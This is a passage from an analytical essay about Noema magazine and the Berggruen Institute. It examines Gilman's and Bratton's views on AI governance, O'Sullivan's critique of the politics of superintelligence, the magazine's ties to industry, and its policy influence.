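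AI as a whole looked more "global" than "planetary" on Gilman's test of intention, but Bratton calls planetary-scale computation an "accidental megastructure" because companies and governments planned its parts and nobody planned the whole. An individual model would then be a global matter, while the unplanned behavior of billions of interacting agents might be a planetary one. But whereas billions of people cause carbon emissions by burning fuel, only a few companies train the most capable models, so the countries where those companies operate could do a great deal without any planetary institution.

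### The question of who decides

In 2018, Gilman was already asking who should hold "decision rights" over AI. He later put a similar question to Silicon Valley in *Silicon Valley's Organic Intellectuals*, an essay for his newsletter written after Elon Musk's time at DOGE, the US government's cost-cutting office. The phrase "organic intellectuals" comes from the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci, who used it for thinkers who come out of a particular class and give it a view of the world. Gilman names seven: Curtis Yarvin, Ben Goertzel, Stewart Brand, Balaji Srinivasan, Peter Thiel, Marc Andreessen and Kevin Kelly. They range from Yarvin, who wants to run the state like a company under an all-powerful chief executive, to Kelly, who expects order to emerge from networks.

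Gilman says they share a hostility to the twentieth-century planning state. He argues that all of them except Yarvin avoid the question of power. They talk about decentralization and voluntary association, but not about how to settle conflicts, protect minorities or hold anyone responsible when things go wrong. In his experience, several of them get annoyed when he brings it up. Not all of them are his opponents. Brand co-founded the consultancy where Gilman once worked, and Gilman told Long Now that Brand was a key influence on the book.

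One reader objected that Gilman had taken the talk of decentralization too much at face value. The reader argued that these visions would centralize economic and communications power in the hands of the men promoting them, and merely move the center of government from the East Coast to the West. The objection is strong against Thiel, whom Gilman himself describes as a defender of concentrated power, but much weaker against Brand. Another reader doubted that Brand and Yarvin belong on the same list. Gilman replied that grouping them brings out their common hostility to the planning state. It may, but the grouping also makes it easier to blame all seven for the worst ideas of one or two.

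Bratton is not on the list, but parts of the Agentworld brief would fit Gilman's description, especially the preference for "Bottom up utility search" over "Top down regulatory control systems". Judging from Antikythera's description of a March 2026 lecture, Bratton would answer that cheap and widely available AI will itself challenge concentrated power. It might, since a good AI lawyer strengthens a tenant's position against a landlord. But if a handful of companies own the models and the data centers, they still control the AI that everybody uses. They can raise the price or change the rules, and the tenant has no vote on it. Diffusion alone therefore doesn't answer the reader's earlier objection.

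Still, Bratton has said that the question is the right one, and he has thought harder than Gilman about what a court or review board with agents in it would look like. Gilman has a principle for placing authority but has not applied it to AI, and his planetary institutions would also need someone to appoint and restrain them. The two disagree mainly about timing. Gilman's essay implies that someone should be answerable before a new system replaces an old one, while Bratton expects institutions to take shape as people use the technology. Bratton's approach seems better for mistakes that people can undo, but Gilman's seems better for irreversible ones.

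Gilman came close to raising this with Bratton at the 2022 launch, when he asked, "What about the politics of this?" Bratton described hemispherical stacks and synthetic catallaxy but did not say who should decide anything, and Gilman went on to the next question.

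## Noema's coverage of AI and its reach into policy

Noema, which published that interview, grew out of The WorldPost, a publication the Berggruen Institute ran first with HuffPost and later with The Washington Post. The Institute now publishes Noema by itself, online and in print. Noema's editors say they want to help build a more sustainable and equitable world but "do not promote any particular set of national, economic or partisan interests".

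That is a promise not to favor a country, an industry or a party. It does not cover independence from the Institute, which would be hard for the editors to claim. According to Noema, editor-in-chief Nathan Gardels co-founded the Institute, is still a senior adviser there, and has written two books on governance with Nicolas Berggruen.

### What Gilman wrote

Noema credits the writer and illustrator of each essay but not the editor who commissioned or worked on it, so there is no way to measure Gilman's influence on the AI coverage as a whole. Besides interviewing Bratton, he wrote the 2026 essay *How To Future-Proof Your Career In The Age Of AI*.

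Gilman argues that as AI makes text and code almost free, the skills that complement them will become more valuable. He cites the economist David Autor, who found with colleagues that analytical and interpersonal work gained value when computers took over routine work such as bookkeeping. In his view, a junior lawyer's flawless contract will be worth little once a model can draft one in minutes, but a lawyer who can guess which clause will cause political trouble, and negotiate around it, will be worth more. Gilman calls this the "judgment economy" and expects it to reward a broad liberal arts education over narrow specialization.

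This works only while judgment stays scarce. If AI becomes good at anticipating political trouble, that skill will lose value too. Gilman adds "(yet)" to five of his claims about what AI can't do, and near the end he admits that progress may overtake them. He also worries that companies will cut the junior jobs in which people learn judgment.

He then repeats a question that Gardels often asks in Noema, "who will own the robots?", and calls it perhaps the most important political and economic question of our time. He expects revolt or worse if a few rich people take all the profit while millions lose their jobs. But his main proposal is wider access to a broad education, which doesn't settle who will own the robots.

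### What else the editors choose

The magazine's other AI essays are mostly about culture, work and what it means to be human. In *When AI & Human Worlds Collide*, Bariach (2026) asks whether worlds made by AI could shape the real one. In *Now Entering*, Horwath (2026) writes about AI making knowledge work more uniform. If that is happening, the independent judgment Gilman values will become rarer and harder to learn. In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, the philosopher Shannon Vallor (2024) argues that talk of "superhuman" AI erases what matters most about being human. Rees's interview about AI as a break in the history of philosophy has similar themes.

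The theme of the fall 2026 print issue is a possible new "Axial Age", a period in which people rethink their religious and ethical foundations. AI, genetic engineering and synthetic biology may be bringing it on, according to the Berggruen Institute's *Noema VII* (2026).

On September 29, Noema (2026) published a reading list of ten pieces on AI, signed by its editors. Gardels's author page has an item with the same subtitle dated October 23, so he probably recommended the list again under his own name. Gilman's essay comes first. Two others also concern work and money. Autor argues that AI could help rebuild the middle class by letting more people do expert work, and Saffron Huang and Sam Manning write about how to share the wealth AI creates. Jacob Dreyer asks why the Chinese seem more optimistic about AI than Americans, and Houda Nait El Barj asks what people will still need from one another.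 The list also includes a conversation with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, two essays on machine consciousness and the consideration machines might deserve, Vallor's essay, and one by James O'Sullivan on the politics of superintelligence.

Judging by the titles and summaries, nobody on the list makes the full case that advanced AI could escape human control and kill people on a large scale. Schmidt probably comes closest, since he discusses when to "pull the plug". Vallor and O'Sullivan both attack the way people talk about superhuman AI, so the list covers objections to the argument more than the argument itself. It also has little on practical governance questions, such as who should test models before release or who should pay when they cause harm. Nobody on the list seems to argue for building AI faster with fewer rules, though Bratton does in other work connected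 to the Institute.

### O'Sullivan on superintelligence

In December 2025, Noema published *The Politics Of Superintelligence* by O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities at University College Cork. O'Sullivan starts from the fact that the people who warn most loudly about superintelligence are often building it. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both describe AI as a threat to humanity while racing to develop it. O'Sullivan thinks the warnings help them argue that if a godlike machine is coming anyway, the public needs responsible experts to handle it, and those experts need a great deal of money, few rules and the power to decide for everyone else.

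O'Sullivan traces the idea from Cold War strategists at the RAND Corporation, through Eliezer Yudkowsky's circle of "rationalists", to Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He compares the rationalists' work to medieval theology, brilliant but disconnected from how engineers built AI, though he grants that it clarified some questions about control that later proved useful. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good through careful calculation, then supplied money for research and people for government posts. He concludes that the idea spread because a rich movement promoted it, not because experts broadly agreed that it was urgent.

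His best evidence that companies put profit first is OpenAI's crisis of November 2023. The board, whose job was to restrain the company, fired Altman over concerns about his candor. Employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion, offered to hire them and Altman. Altman soon came back, and board members resigned. This is a strong example, but it shows only that safety commitments gave way to money and loyalty, not that everyone who made them was insincere.

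O'Sullivan also describes how a prediction can become self-fulfilling. Investors fund companies because human-level AI seems near, researchers follow the money, and governments hold back from regulating their national champions. Other kinds of AI research then get less money. Private investors keep any gains from the promised breakthroughs, but if those don't come, the public is left with the cost of power-hungry data centers and an industrial policy built around them.

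Meanwhile, he says, people neglect the harm AI already does. Amazon's warehouse workers follow handheld devices that set their routes and track their breaks. Content moderators, mostly in poorer countries, look at images of child abuse so AI can learn to filter them. Police use facial recognition to identify protesters. His remedies include giving workers a say over the software that manages them, public or cooperative ownership of computing power, and citizens' assemblies with real authority over uses such as predictive policing.

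Altman may profit from warning about the dangers of AI, but the warning could still be true, and not everyone who gives it profits. Yudkowsky, a central figure in O'Sullivan's history, has called for governments to shut down the development of advanced AI, which would ruin the companies that supposedly benefit from his ideas. O'Sullivan's account is much better at explaining why an executive would talk about danger and keep building than why someone would talk about danger and demand a halt.

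He also treats attention to future risks as if it came at the expense of present harms, but his own examples only partly support this. He admits that the European Union's AI Act deals with present harms and that Joe Biden's executive order on AI covered civil rights and labor. He writes about that order as if it were still in force, but Donald Trump had revoked it in January 2025. American workers lost its protections because of an election, rather than because officials were focused on superintelligence.

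The two concerns can support each other. In *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, Émile P. Torres (2026) complains that companies are deploying extremely dangerous technology without the public's consent. On that view, the danger is a reason for democratic control. O'Sullivan himself suggests that developers be required to show their systems are safe before release and that treaties could limit the most dangerous research, which many people who fear superintelligence also want.

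### What progress in 2026 does to the argument

O'Sullivan calls superintelligence "theoretical" and the research about it "speculative fiction". He notes that people have been promising human-level AI within a couple of decades since the mid-twentieth century. Those failed forecasts were a fair reason for doubt, but they become a poor guide once the machines start doing the work. In October 2026 Noema itself published an essay by Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2026), *A New Dawn For Mathematical Progress*, whose subtitle describes AI as "already a transformative chapter in the story of mathematics".

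Superintelligence, as O'Sullivan defined it, would surpass people in every domain and be able to improve itself. Success in mathematics doesn't show that a system meets this definition, partly because a computer can check a proof but not a diplomatic strategy. Still, real systems are much closer to his definition than when he wrote, and working out how to control such systems now looks more like preparation than distraction.

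He says his case doesn't depend on whether superintelligence arrives, and this is partly right. Who decides what to build matters more if the systems are powerful, but the complaint about wasted attention depends heavily on powerful systems being far off.

Other critics have continued to make the political argument even as AI has advanced over the year. In September 2026, Nathalie Maréchal asked in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know* why society is betting the economy and democracy on "cult-like beliefs" about AI. Philip Ball (2026) accepts in the title of *A New Age of Mathematics Has Arrived* that AI has changed mathematics, but he still attacks the "techno-utopianism" behind it. Ball's position is easier to defend than O'Sullivan's because it doesn't depend on AI being weak.

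### Ties to the technology industry

The most revealing list of the magazine's connections dates from the partnership with The Washington Post, when an article by Gardels on gene editing ended with the names of a 44-member advisory council. Members included Musk, Reid Hoffman, the Twitter co-founder Jack Dorsey, and Jeff Skoll, eBay's first president. Another was Peter Schwartz, a co-founder of Gilman's old consultancy, Global Business Network. Politicians were a larger group, with 11 former heads of state or government, among them Tony Blair and Gerhard Schröder.

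The list predates Noema, so it does not show who advises the magazine now, and an advisory council is not the same as the Institute's board. The ties to the AI programs are more concrete. Hoffman backed Rees's school after it left the Institute, and Antikythera has its own venture arm.

Noema's coverage does not look deferential to technology executives in general. O'Sullivan calls Anthropic's commitment to safety "elaborate safety theatre" and accuses Altman of posing as humanity's champion. He attacks Musk, the former adviser, for his warnings about AI and for the air pollution his AI company causes in a largely Black part of Memphis. The editors published his piece and put it on their list of ten. In his own essay, Gilman disagrees with a forecast by Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, that AI will automate most white-collar tasks within 18 months, and calls the investor Peter Thiel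 "demon-obsessed". He is less skeptical of executives who agree with him, and quotes Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Jack Clark of Anthropic to support his view of judgment.

The magazine seems softer on the Institute's own people. Gilman hardly pressed Bratton in the launch interview, and Gardels gave Rees a similarly friendly platform. Readers probably have less reason to worry that Noema protects Silicon Valley than that it promotes the Institute's programs.

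### How Gilman thinks ideas reach power

In *The Quiet Power Behind Policy*, published in his newsletter, Gilman says that think tanks like his own both solve problems for politicians and influence which problems seem worth solving. He says they can also widen the Overton window, the range of policies that people consider politically acceptable, by arguing for a radical proposal until it sounds sensible. He admits that this can make politics more polarized.

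He considers the cynical alternative, that politicians decide what they want and then find an intellectual to justify it. He thinks this happens often, but that ideas also change what politicians can imagine doing. Even so, he concludes that a think tank's impact depends less on how good its ideas are than on "the proximity of its allies to actual power".

Gilman's examples of think tank influence are the Center for American Progress under Biden and the Heritage Foundation under Trump. The Center placed many of its former staff in Biden's administration, and its founder, John Podesta, later oversaw $370 billion in clean energy subsidies. Gilman also credits the Center with shaping the Build Back Better Act, which he lists among Biden's achievements. That bill never became law, though much of its climate spending later passed in the Inflation Reduction Act. A cynic could still doubt the think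 tank's influence in both cases, since a president who hires from a think tank probably already liked its ideas.

O'Sullivan's history of the superintelligence idea fits Gilman's theory well. In O'Sullivan's account, effective altruists had an unusual idea, money to develop it and people in government who took it seriously. If Gilman's theory is right, the movement O'Sullivan criticizes has been much better placed to affect AI policy than O'Sullivan or Noema.

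### Readers and policymakers

There is decent evidence that people read Noema's AI essays. O'Sullivan's essay drew 183 comments on the technology site Slashdot, in a discussion titled *Are Warnings of Superintelligence 'Inevitability' Masking a Grab for Power?* RealClearBooks (2025), which collects links to essays and reviews, recommended the essay within days. In November 2026 the Italian weekly Internazionale ran a translation of Gilman's essay on work, *Il valore del lavoro umano*, as a cover story.

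The magazine has also won many prizes, but they have little to do with AI policy. In the Los Angeles Press Club's 2026 awards, O'Sullivan's essay took second place for Andreion De Castro's animation, not for its argument. Noema's winning entries that year dealt with subjects such as solar storms, air conditioning in the Gulf and Chinese pet owners. Laura Hartenberger's *What AI Teaches Us About Good Writing*, an earlier winner, was about AI and prose.

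Whether Noema's AI essays influence governance is an open question, and comments, reposts and prizes are not enough to settle it. A citation in a law, a legislative hearing or an official report would be much better evidence, though officials sometimes cite an essay to lend weight to a decision they have already made. The strongest evidence would be a policymaker saying that a particular essay had led them to change a proposal.

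By Gilman's test, it also matters whom the readers work for. An essay that reaches the official drafting an AI bill could have more effect than one with a million readers. The old advisory council had many members who had held power, but most of them had already left office, and lending their names to a publication doesn't mean they carried its ideas into government. The closest the Institute's AI work came to direct access to policymakers was probably the series of salons for members of Congress that Rees helped organize, but that was an Aspen Institute project.

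Gilman also has a longer-term defense. When Roueché asked how the Institute would cope with voters who wanted to retreat into the nation-state, Gilman cited Milton Friedman, with whom he disagrees about almost everything. Friedman's free-market ideas were far outside the academic mainstream in the early 1960s, but a generation later he had a Nobel Prize and admirers in high office. Gilman concludes that intellectuals should keep ideas alive until what seemed impossible becomes inevitable. This may be true, but it makes failure very hard to recognize. Far more writers have had their ideas stay alive in a few magazines without ever gaining influence.

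### The objection from the countryside

Roueché recalled to Gilman that at the Institute's Planetary Summit, Holly Jean Buck described the event as exactly what conservative rural communities fear, a room full of technocrats making decisions for them. Buck studies those communities and has written for Noema.

Gilman didn't dispute the description. He said the Institute has "an unquestionably elite theory of change", meaning it tries to change the world by influencing people who are already close to power. But he said deep change usually needs outside pressure too. His main example was the American civil rights movement, in which Thurgood Marshall spent two decades bringing cases through the courts while Martin Luther King led marches. He gave Trump as a less welcome example, since Trump took over the government with a movement of people who had felt marginal to it.

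This answer is candid and probably right about how change happens, but it doesn't fully address Buck's point about who has the right to decide. Marshall and King were working for people who shared their goals. A rural community that distrusts planetary institutions may not want to be the grassroots half of the Institute's plan. The objection applies to Gilman with some force because he criticizes Silicon Valley's thinkers for avoiding questions about power.

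He also didn't name a movement the Institute could work with. O'Sullivan's essay suggests several candidates for work on AI. Unions have negotiated limits on algorithmic management and pressed for the right to audit workplace software. Indigenous organizations in Canada and New Zealand have written rules that give communities collective control over their data.
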